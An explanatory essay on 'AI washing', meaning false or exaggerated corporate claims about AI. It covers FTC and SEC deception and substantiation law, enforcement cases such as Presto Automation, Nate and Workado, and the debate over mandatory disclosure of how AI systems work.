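# Regulating AI Washing and Requiring Companies to Disclose How Their AI Systems Work

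## What AI washing is, and what it means to disclose a system's mechanism

AI washing means making false, exaggerated or unsupported claims about whether a company or product uses artificial intelligence (AI), who owns that AI, or what it can do. Companies do it to win customers and raise money. In the United States, several authorities act against it under laws that predate the technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what sellers tell customers, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws. Some newer laws go further by requiring companies to disclose facts about how their AI systems work. The main dispute is whether those requirements help anyone judge a system.

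The term "AI washing" copies "greenwashing", an older word for exaggerating how little harm a product does to the environment. The technology research firm Gartner (2017) made that comparison in July 2017, when it complained that many vendors were "AI washing" by applying the AI label too freely. By then, more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as sellers of AI. Accounts of the term's origin often date it too late, crediting the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, with defining it in 2019. The institute's own summary of the *AI Now 2019 Report*, by Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019), describes protest movements against harmful uses of AI and does not mention the term.

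The comparison with greenwashing is fair in at least one respect. As Elsayed (2026) points out in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, both practices depend on the company knowing something that outsiders can hardly verify. Fortune (2026) also cites a lack of common standards, counting more than 200 sets of AI ethics principles and guidelines by 2023. That count supports the point less than it seems to, because a set of ethics principles would not settle what a seller may call AI.

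### Four claims that can be false

Suppose a company sells a service that reads invoices. A customer uploads a scan of a supplier's bill, and the service returns the supplier's name, the date, the amount due and the account to charge. The company advertises that its own AI reads invoices with no human input, at 99% accuracy. This advertisement makes four claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

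In the crudest form of AI washing, the service contains no AI at all. Elsayed calls such a claim "fictitious" and gives the example of a workflow built on fixed rules that the seller has rebranded as AI-powered. Even this form can be hard to prove, because people disagree about what AI is. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told IEEE Spectrum (2019) that the term "has no well-defined meaning". Axios's *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) noted that it covers everything from deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data, to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which are huge sets of hand-written rules. Gartner defined AI more narrowly, as systems that change their behaviour without explicit programming, based on data and observation. An invoice reader built on fixed rules would therefore count as AI in the broad usage but not under Gartner's definition.

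The claim that a service works without people is easier to assess. Axios reported that Engineer.ai raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas secretly made the apps. According to the same article, people often step in when software fails at tasks such as scanning documents. That arrangement is not dishonest. Andrew Ng, the founder of the AI company Landing.ai, told Axios that many AI systems need a lot of human help at first, and that trouble starts when a company misrepresents how much automation it has at the time. A claim of full automation can therefore be false when the company makes it, even if it is a reasonable forecast.

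A company can also mislead people about whether it owns its AI. The invoice company may have rented its AI from a larger developer and written only the page where customers upload their scans. None of the six types of AI washing in Elsayed's classification covers this, which is a gap because investors pay for technology that competitors cannot get. The SEC's case against Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering to drive-through restaurants, involved both borrowed technology and hidden human labour.

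The 99% figure is a claim about performance, so it needs a different kind of proof. Payroll records would show whether typists are at work, but only a test on real invoices would show how many the service gets right. Elsayed combines the two claims in one example, a service that uses human workers but whose seller advertises it as fully autonomous and 99% accurate. The claims are better kept separate, since either could be true without the other. Most of Elsayed's remaining types of AI washing create a false impression without a flatly false statement: vague words such as "smart", a token AI feature that changes nothing, silence about known failures, or an ethics pledge with no policy behind it.

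Some companies do the reverse and hide the AI they use. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers judge both practices, calls this "deceptive denial." GZERO Media's *What is "human-washing"?* gives the example of a startup that claimed "We're not AIs" in an advertisement featuring a deepfake of its chief executive. In 2026 journalists also began to use "AI washing" for a separate subject, employers who blame layoffs on AI when the cuts had other causes.

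### The layers of a mechanism

A system's mechanism is whatever produces its output, including any people involved. The mechanism has at least five parts, so saying that a company should "disclose how its AI works" is vague unless one specifies which part it should describe.

At its simplest, disclosing a system's mechanism means saying who or what does the work. In an invoice-reading service, for example, software might read the clean scans and pass the doubtful ones to a contractor's staff, who type in the figures by hand. If the staff handle 30 of every 100 invoices, the claim "AI reads your invoices" is mostly true, but the claim "no human input" is false.

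A system's mechanism also includes whose technology it uses. The seller may have trained a model itself, rented one, or bought the whole service and put its own name on it. If the developer of a rented model replaces it with a new version, the invoice service changes too, and the seller may not know how.

The technique determines how the service fails. A set of fixed rules might look for the word "Total" and copy the number beside it. If the layout is unfamiliar, it will probably return a blank, and someone will notice. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can handle layouts that nobody planned for, but it may also return a plausible number that appears nowhere on the page. A bookkeeper would want to guard against these failures in different ways.

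Data is a separate layer, because two services can use the same technique but have learned from different invoices. A service that learned from large retailers' printed English-language bills may do badly on a handwritten bill from a Polish plumber. This layer also includes what the seller does with customers' documents afterwards, such as whether it keeps them to train its next model.

The last layer, which outsiders are least likely to notice, is the objective the company steers the output toward. If the invoice service also recommends which bills to pay first, customers will assume the recommendations are meant to spare them late fees. But the seller might earn a commission from a lender each time a customer borrows to pay a bill early, and might have tuned the recommendations to increase borrowing. Customers would then be misled even if every other layer were exactly as advertised.

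The FTC took up this layer in July 2026, when it sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. Inside Privacy (2026) observed that the agency's earlier work on AI had largely concerned claims about what the systems could do. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), such steering may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. A company may be able to avoid the problem by being truthful about its model's aims, but it would have to make clear that it ranks other objectives above the ones consumers asked for or would expect. The lender's commission is a commercial motive, not an ideological one, but the FTC's reasoning rests on what consumers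 expect, so it seems to apply there too.

Measured performance does not belong on this list, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same accuracy figure. Suppose that out of 100 invoices, the software handles 70 by itself and gets 69 right, while staff handle the difficult 30 and get all of them right. The service is 99% accurate. If the software handled all 100 and got only half of the difficult ones right, accuracy would drop to 84%, so the advertised 99% would greatly overstate what the software can do alone.

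A complete description of all five layers would not reveal the error rate either. A percentage given without saying what it measures can mislead even when it is correct. If an invoice has ten fields and the service gets each one right 99% of the time, with errors falling independently, the chance that the whole invoice is right is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so about one invoice in ten would contain a mistake.

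### Deception, proof and puffery

US consumer law has no special rules for AI washing, so the general rules on deception apply. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it is material. The agency need not show that anyone was misled. It considers the net impression of the whole advertisement, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. A seller is not liable for every unreasonable misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

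Under the 1983 statement, if an advertisement conveys more than one meaning to reasonable consumers, the seller is liable for any that is false. This matters because the meaning of "AI" is unclear. If a fair number of an invoice company's customers reasonably took "AI" to mean software that learns, the company could not safely reply that some textbooks count its fixed rules as AI. The FTC also judges an advertisement aimed at a trained audience by what that audience knows, so a pitch that would deceive shopkeepers might be acceptable if made to software engineers.

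A fact is material if it is likely to affect the customer's choice. (Securities law applies a similar test, based on a reasonable investor.) The FTC presumes that express claims are material because companies do not pay to advertise things they think nobody cares about. It also does not ask whether consumers' preferences are justified, so a claim about mechanism can be material even when the mechanism makes no difference to the results. If typists and software read invoices equally well but customers prefer software, a seller who passes off typists as software has still made a false and material claim.

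Substantiation is the evidence that a seller must have for an objective claim. The FTC requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it. Its plain-language guidance explains that this means objective evidence, and that the kind of evidence needed depends on the claim. The requirement exists because, according to the 1983 statement, an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. An invoice company that advertised 99% accuracy without running a test would therefore violate the requirement even if the figure later turned out to be right.

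Puffery is praise that ordinary customers do not take seriously, and the law does not prohibit it. "The smartest way to pay your bills" is probably puffery. But whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on its context. When the seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was mere puffing, the FTC disagreed, because the phrase lent weight to other, grossly exaggerated claims in the same advertisement. By the same reasoning, a word like "intelligent" could be puffery in one advertisement but not in another.

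Boilerplate is standard wording that would be equally true of many companies or systems. "Our AI may make errors, and customers should review its output" is true of any AI invoice reader, so it doesn't help a customer choose one. Boilerplate does not excuse a false claim. The makers of Listerine mouthwash included pro forma statements that it could not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the statements did not correct the false message. But when no false message accompanies it, boilerplate is usually true, so a law against false claims does not prohibit it.

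### Banning falsehood and requiring speech

All of these concepts belong to a ban on misleading people, which leaves a company considerable freedom to say nothing. Suppose two sellers of invoice data both use typists. One advertises that AI reads the invoices, a half-truth that is misleading because it leaves out the typists. The other promises the data within the hour without mentioning how it gets the data, and has probably done nothing wrong.

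The FTC's 1983 statement says that not every omission is deceptive, even when the information would benefit consumers. It cites a complaint that shoppers would wrongly assume unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska had been handmade there by Alaska Natives. The FTC dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence that shoppers assumed this. An invoice company that doesn't disclose how it does its work could make the same defence, at least until most customers come to expect that software does this kind of work.

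A duty to speak closes that gap by requiring a company to disclose the fact whether or not it has said anything on the subject. The 1983 statement also includes an example of this, the FTC's rule on home insulation. The rule sets a method for testing how well insulation works and requires sellers to disclose the resulting figure, the R-value, in their advertising. The FTC based the general duty on unfairness rather than deception, because buyers had no standard measurement to go by and so could not reasonably avoid a bad choice. The R-value is a measured result and does not describe what is inside the insulation. A legislature that imposes a duty to speak on AI companies must likewise decide whether to require them to disclose the mechanism, the results, or both.

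### Who needs to know what

What counts as disclosing a system's mechanism depends on the audience. Investors in an issuer (a company that sells shares or other securities) want to know whether its profits can grow. If people type up a third of the invoices, wage costs rise along with sales, and if the company rents its model, a competitor can rent it too. Frank Chen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Axios that investors in supposed AI startups now need detective skills to distinguish real machine learning from "a big team in the Philippines transcribing speech manually". Issuers already owe investors regular reports on their business and its risks, so they can withhold less than an ordinary seller can. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that the SEC's enforcement chief has lawyers looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of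 AI properly.

A buyer mostly needs to know the price and the error rate on invoices like its own. The mechanism matters for things the error rate doesn't measure, such as whether strangers at a contractor's office will see confidential bills, or whether the service will slow down at the end of the month when everyone uploads at once. Many buyers are also deployers, organisations that use someone else's AI system in their own work, and they have to answer to their own customers when it goes wrong.

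Overseers, such as regulators, auditors, procurement offices and hospital committees, check a system on behalf of others and need the most detail about it. An auditor who finds that the invoice service has approved the same bill twice must work out which layer failed and who is responsible. The auditor needs more detail than any buyer would read, and a way to confirm that it is true.

People who accept all this still disagree about what the law should do. Supporters of the existing-law position think general laws against fraud and deception are enough. They can cite PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), which describes state attorneys general policing AI products with existing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws. Supporters of the disclosure position want the law to require companies to disclose specified facts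 about a system's mechanism, even if they have made no claims about it. Supporters of the testing position expect such descriptions to become boilerplate and want someone to measure the results instead.

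## The case that existing law is enough: false claims to investors

SEC chair Paul Atkins is the most prominent supporter of relying on existing law to govern AI claims to investors. Issuers already have to report what is material about their business, and Atkins thinks this duty covers AI as well as it covers anything else. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) said investors could rely on the current rules to learn how AI affects a company's financial results, what risks it brings and how it matters to the business model. He was opposing AI-specific requirements, which the committee was about to consider.

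Atkins calls the current rules "principles-based", meaning that they set a general test and leave each company to apply it. The test is materiality, or whether a reasonable shareholder would probably weigh a fact before investing. Suppose an invoice-reading company relies on typists for a third of its work while telling investors that its costs will barely rise as it grows. It has to mention the typists because they are material. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot to draft emails probably has nothing to report. A fixed list of questions about AI would make both companies answer. Atkins (2026) warned in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* that without some limit "a morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate".

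SEC staff had read the rules in much the same way under the previous chair, Gary Gensler. In June 2024, the agency's corporate finance staff said that existing requirements could apply to material information about AI, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The statement created no new obligations, but the staff planned to look at whether companies described their own particular risks, discussed current or planned uses of AI, and had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects.

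The position also depends on punishing companies that lie. Atkins describes the SEC's duty to protect investors as "technology neutral", so the same fraud rules apply to a false claim about AI as to one about an oil well.

### Negligence and intent

The SEC can choose among several fraud provisions, which differ mainly in what it must prove about the company's state of mind. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act forbids anyone selling securities to obtain money through an untrue statement of material fact or a half-truth that misleads by omission. The SEC need only prove negligence under this provision, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 ban fraud more broadly but require scienter, an intent to deceive, though courts generally accept recklessness too.

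If the invoice company's chief executive tells investors that no people are involved, relying on something an engineer once said and never checking it, that is probably negligence. It is intentional deception if the chief executive makes the same claim while signing the typists' pay cheques. The SEC can pursue both cases. Shareholders suing on their own behalf mostly use Rule 10b-5, which requires evidence of scienter, and criminal prosecutors must prove deliberate fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

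### Presto Automation

The SEC's best-documented AI-washing case is against Presto Automation, whose product Presto Voice takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had mostly sold tablets for paying at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with a listed shell company and wanted investors to see it as an AI business with room to grow. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the order that settled the case, Presto had no voice AI of its own that a restaurant could use.

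Presto therefore licensed the technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on the supplier's AI. Presto nevertheless wrote of "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology" in filings and press releases. One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC found this inadequate because investors could not tell from it how heavily Presto depended on the supplier.

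In September 2022 Presto began installing a version it had built itself. The software transcribed the customer's speech for workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere, who entered every order because the system could not process one without them. The software then converted the confirmation into speech. Yet in five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. It had made the same claim about the Hi Auto units without knowing in any detail how much human help they needed. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version of its own software that could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of them.

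Presto also told investors that its "automated order completion" rates were 95% to 99% at its largest customer, and that its "non-intervention" rates were above 95%. Both measures counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so if a worker in the Philippines typed in the whole order and the restaurant's staff did nothing, Presto counted the order as having no intervention. The figures were unreliable even by Presto's own definition. In December 2023 the company disclosed that the average rate for its own technology was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%.

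Several executives had seen the problem. In October 2022 one advised colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was giving investors its 95% figure when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto changed its filings only after it learned that the SEC was investigating, and the first figure it then gave was also misleading. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. A month later it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that most of the others needed an agent for every order.

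The SEC charged Presto under section 17(a)(2). The executives' messages might have supported a charge that required intent, but the SEC did not bring one, and Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also charged Presto with failing to maintain disclosure controls, because nobody at the company was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's financial condition, cooperation and corrections.

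The Presto case is good evidence that existing law covers false claims about AI made to investors. The SEC dealt with the use of another company's technology, undisclosed human labour and a misleading statistic without any rule written for AI. Much of the case concerned omissions, which the half-truth rule covers. Once Presto had called the technology its own, it had to disclose whose it was. The case is much weaker evidence that enforcement comes in time to protect investors, because more than three years passed between the first misleading statements and the order. In the meantime, investors put about $55.5 million into an offering tied to the merger and another $9.5 million into a private sale of shares in May 2023, five months before Presto began to correct its filings.

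### Investment advisers and founders

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers, ten months before the Presto order. Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it fed its clients' data to an AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia lacked the capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely claimed that its platform offered expert AI-driven forecasts. The SEC charged both under the Investment Advisers Act, whose Marketing Rule forbids untrue statements of material fact in an adviser's advertisements. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

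Individuals have faced harsher treatment. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the case of Kubient, an advertising technology company that promoted its AI software for detecting fake advertisement views in its share offering. Kubient told investors that the software had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the software had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. But prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud scheme, so his sentence is weak evidence of the penalty for a false claim about AI alone.

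The prosecution of Albert Saniger should be a better guide. Saniger founded Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to complete purchases on any retailer's website with a single tap. He raised more than $40 million, telling investors that the app could work "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app's automation rate was effectively zero. Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the AI never completed purchases consistently, so hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made them by hand. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret. Nate also allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the app would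 seem to work smoothly.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported that Saniger entered his plea in December 2025. The court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5, 2026. The SEC's parallel civil suit moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain.

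Quinn Emanuel calls the Saniger case the first AI disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement, but a jury has already convicted someone who made false claims about AI. *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal jury in Nevada found Brent Kovar guilty of taking roughly $24 million from at least 400 investors through a company he marketed as using AI. Kovar was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and that would have been a crime whatever he had said about AI. The Saniger case matters more for AI washing because Nate did deliver the shoes its users ordered, and the alleged fraud lies almost wholly in the claim that AI, rather than people, completed the purchases.

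### Lawsuits by shareholders

Shareholders can sue without waiting for the government. In a securities class action, a few of them sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares while the alleged falsehood was inflating the price. Quinn Emanuel, using figures from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, counts seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

Courts dismiss complaints about statements too vague to be false, as one did in a case against Upstart, a lending platform that uses AI to assess borrowers. Investors alleged that Upstart had misled them about how good and reliable its AI model was, and about demand for its loans as the market weakened. They sought more than $2.2 billion, according to Willkie (2023), a law firm that represented three of the defendants. In September 2023 Judge Algenon Marbley of the federal court in southern Ohio dismissed the complaint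 about a statement that the AI model was a "fairly magical thing". Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* explains that the court treated this as puffery because nobody could verify it objectively. The judge let investors pursue their complaints about two other statements, both of which loan records could contradict: that the model had a "significant advantage" over traditional models based on credit scores, and that it could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy.

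At this stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so letting a claim proceed does not mean that the statement was false. Upstart asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the investors had failed on one essential factor in the test for scienter. Mealey's *Judge Won't Rethink Partial Dismissal Of Stock Drop Suit* (2024) reports that he refused in August 2024 because no single factor decides that test. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) reports that a shareholder filed a second suit in April 2026, after Upstart admitted that a newer model had "overreacted" to economic signals and approved too few loans, and its shares fell about 10%. Both disputes concern only the performance of Upstart's AI, which was real.

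The case against GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace for bulky goods, was about how its technology worked. The company had told investors that its technology used "complex AI software". The plaintiffs alleged that it relied on manual computations that needed 100 IT employees to keep going. A federal court in New York let the claim proceed in January 2025, largely because confidential witnesses from the company's IT and supply chain staff supported it, according to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025).

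A ruling on Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business, depended on small differences in wording. The court let shareholders challenge the chief executive's statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", because an investor could take it to mean that no person was involved. It dismissed their complaint about "fully driverless", because the companies had consistently explained that this meant no safety driver in the car and had disclosed that they used remote operators. A company that plainly states what part people play in running its system gets some protection in court, which gives companies a reason to disclose this even where no rule requires it.

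Shareholders have not done especially well overall. Lawyers at Alston & Bird, writing in Law360, examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss AI-related class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and all nine dismissed at least part of the case. The suits were no more likely to survive than securities class actions in general. Shareholders often struggle because they need specific facts about the technology before they can force the company to hand over documents. The GigaCloud plaintiffs had insiders who could describe the work. In a suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, a confidential witness said only that the autopilot department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerated, and the court found this too vague. Private suits therefore work best when someone from inside the company talks, and do less to expose how its technology works when the company has kept that secret.

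### The SEC's attention in late 2026

The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on October 30, 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, as investors feared that circular deals were inflating an AI bubble. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main concern is "accurate disclosures about material information" and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to provide them. Woodcock identified no company or filing under examination, so his remarks are a warning and don't yet show that the SEC will act against large AI companies.

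*Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reported on October 1 that the SEC had sued two shell entities over a fake AI trading platform for cryptocurrency. The SEC alleges that they impersonated advisers at well-known firms in WhatsApp groups, promoted AI trading signals that never existed and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. Nobody doubts that existing law covers fraud this crude. But it differs from the case of a listed company that has a real product and cites a misleading statistic, and the SEC has to pursue both kinds of case with the same staff.

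### Whether the penalties are large enough

A law can cover every kind of lie and still fail to prevent lying if the penalties are too small or too rare. A company that cares only about money will lie whenever the gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the total penalty. If a false claim about AI brings in $5 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the total penalty must exceed $50 million to deter the lie, because the company keeps the money nine times out of ten. That total includes any gain the SEC takes back, so if it recovers the full $5 million, the fine must still exceed $45 million.

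The penalties for AI washing have been far below this. At a 10% chance of being caught, Delphia's $225,000 penalty is an expected cost of $22,500, which would deter only lies expected to gain less than that. Presto was fined nothing, so the fine could not have been a deterrent even if being caught were certain. The offerings brought Presto about $59 million after costs. Most of that can't be counted as a gain from lying, since Presto might have raised much of it without the false statements. But if they accounted for even a tenth, the gain was nearly $6 million.

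These cases are not unusually lenient either. The SEC (2026) obtained $343 million in civil penalties in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. It filed 235 standalone actions, excluding follow-on proceedings to bar people from the industry after a conviction or court order. That averages just under $1.5 million per action, about 3% of the $50 million in the example.

The 10% is an assumption, because nobody can count the lies that go undetected, but the available figures give some idea of the trend. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) records that the SEC's total enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, a drop of 40% in two years. The SEC's enforcement division also lost hundreds of employees in about the same period, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. In fiscal 2025 the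 SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case and filed 303 standalone actions, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). Some of the closed matters presumably involved no wrongdoing, so this ratio doesn't show how many guilty companies escape, but it suggests that even a company under investigation has a fair chance of avoiding a penalty.

WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies facing such investigations, warns its clients not to take comfort from the lower enforcement numbers. The SEC's leaders say they don't judge success by case counts, and they want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities, fraud above all. WilmerHale also expects the agency's own AI tools to find anomalies sooner. If so, the chance of detection, p, could rise even as staff numbers fall, but the enforcement totals don't show this yet.

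A better reply from supporters of existing law is that fines are only part of F. Executives can go to prison, the SEC can ban people from running public companies, shareholders can sue for billions, and an exchange can remove a company's shares from trading. Fines are also sometimes large. Nikola, which made electric trucks, agreed to pay $125 million over its founder's misleading claims, including a video of a truck that appeared to be driving under its own power but was rolling down a slope.

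Prison is the most persuasive of these additions because it punishes the person who decides to lie. A founder can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and even a 10% chance of several years in prison might outweigh a large gain. The SEC charged at least one individual in two-thirds of its standalone actions in fiscal 2026, but it can bring only civil charges and must leave criminal cases to the Justice Department. Prosecutors have charged people mainly where the alleged deception was extreme. No one has yet gone to prison in a case like Presto's, which concerned a misleading definition of "non-intervention". A pardon can also undo a sentence. In March 2025, the president fully pardoned Nikola's founder, whom prosecutors had charged over the same conduct.

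Investor lawsuits add less to enforcement than the sums demanded suggest. The $2.2 billion in the Upstart case is only what the investors asked for, and in most AI-related suits the plaintiffs have lost at least some of their claims before reaching a jury. These class actions also depend on a public share price that falls when the truth comes out. Nate never had one, and many AI startups don't either.

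Delisting is the weakest of the additions, at least on the evidence of Presto. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024, five months before the SEC's order, and the SEC did not connect the suspension to the false statements in that order. The threat of delisting does little to deter a company that is about to lose its listing anyway. Fines have a similar problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a startup would have $10 million left when caught, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 50% for a fine to deter a lie worth $5 million. The companies most tempted to exaggerate their AI are often short of money, as Presto was by the time it settled, so for them detection matters far more than the size of the fine.

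The calculation is not by itself a reason for a new duty to disclose. The SEC would have to enforce that duty with the same staff, and a founder who lies in a pitch to investors could also lie on a form. A duty would improve deterrence only if it made lies easier to catch or prove, as it might have in Presto's case. If the company had been required to state what share of orders people entered, it could not have relied on an ambiguous term like "non-intervention", and the SEC could easily have checked that number against the overseas workers' records.

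## The case that existing law is enough: false claims to customers

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argues that existing law is enough to protect customers, much as Atkins does for investors. He told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the agency also helps the AI market grow by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". Fleischaker (2026) quotes this testimony in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a review for the law firm Holland & Knight, and explains the theory behind it, which is that the whole market suffers if buyers cannot trust claims about AI.

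Suppose one company has tested its invoice reader and advertises 90% accuracy, while a competitor has tested nothing and advertises 99% at the same price. Buyers who can't check the claims will choose the competitor. The honest company then loses sales or starts exaggerating too, and after enough disappointments buyers stop believing any seller's claims. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said when the FTC announced its case against Workado that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI providers to reach consumers.

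This is a good reason to punish lies but a weaker reason to do nothing more, because requiring both companies to publish a tested figure would also help the honest one. Whether existing law is enough depends on what the FTC can prove, whom it can hold responsible and how customers benefit.

### How the FTC builds a substantiation case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written text. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado shows how the agency builds a case about an accuracy figure.

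The FTC starts with what a company told customers in its advertising. Workado claimed on its website that its AI-text detector was 98.3% accurate on text from "ChatGPT, GPT4, Claude, & Bard", and said it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. A customer would take this to mean the detector was right about 98 times in 100 on ordinary writing by any of those systems.

The agency then looks for the evidence behind the claim. Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' published test results and did no training or testing of its own.

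The next step is to compare the test conditions with how customers used the product. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it scored 98.3% on academic text. Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy, which could come from AI programs that the students had never used in training. The score was real evidence of accuracy on academic text, but it did not support the claim Workado made to its customers.

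The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, and those results were also online. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%. The model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC charged that the 98% claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated at the time". Because the charge could rest on lack of substantiation alone, the agency did not have to establish how accurate the detector was on marketing copy.

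The FTC used the 53% figure loosely. Its press release gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and Mufarrige compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and it doesn't measure how often the model mislabeled human writing. Suppose the test contained 100 texts of each kind and produced both the 53.2% figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy. The model must then have classified 149 of the 200 texts correctly, about 53 of them AI-written and 96 human-written. It would have wrongly flagged about four human-written texts, while a coin toss would have flagged about 50. The 53% figure is the relevant one for a marketer worried that AI-written copy would be spotted, which is how the complaint uses it, but a student afraid of a false accusation would care about how often human writing is flagged.

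The complaint also describes two falsehoods about how the detector worked. Workado's account of the training data was wrong, and its model was borrowed. But the only count concerns accuracy. The complaint cites the borrowed model and the abstracts used to train it only as reasons to disbelieve the accuracy figure.

### What Workado had to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, forbids Workado to make any claim about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep its test data and a record of how it kept training texts out of the test. It must also keep its reasons for thinking that the test data resemble what customers will submit, a comparison it had skipped. Workado paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

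Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to go further and require independent testing of the detector. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC refused both requests, replying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough.

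The FTC apparently considered making Workado disclose its evidence publicly. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that the company post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on a "Public Statement". The April press release does not list the requirement either, and the FTC told the advocacy groups that it was finalising the order without changes. The negotiators probably dropped the requirement before the settlement and forgot to correct the analysis. Workado now keeps the evidence in its files, and the FTC, but not customers, can demand it.

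### Operation AI Comply and the cases that followed

The FTC announced its first coordinated set of AI cases, Operation AI Comply, against five companies in September 2024, under Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts that FTC staff described three of the five as old-fashioned business opportunity schemes, which sell people a supposed way to earn money. The schemes now used AI to attract buyers.

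DoNotPay is the clearest case of AI washing among the five. It sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service's legal documents were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Like Workado's, the case was about evidence, but here the advertising set the standard, because a company that calls its product a lawyer has to compare it with one.

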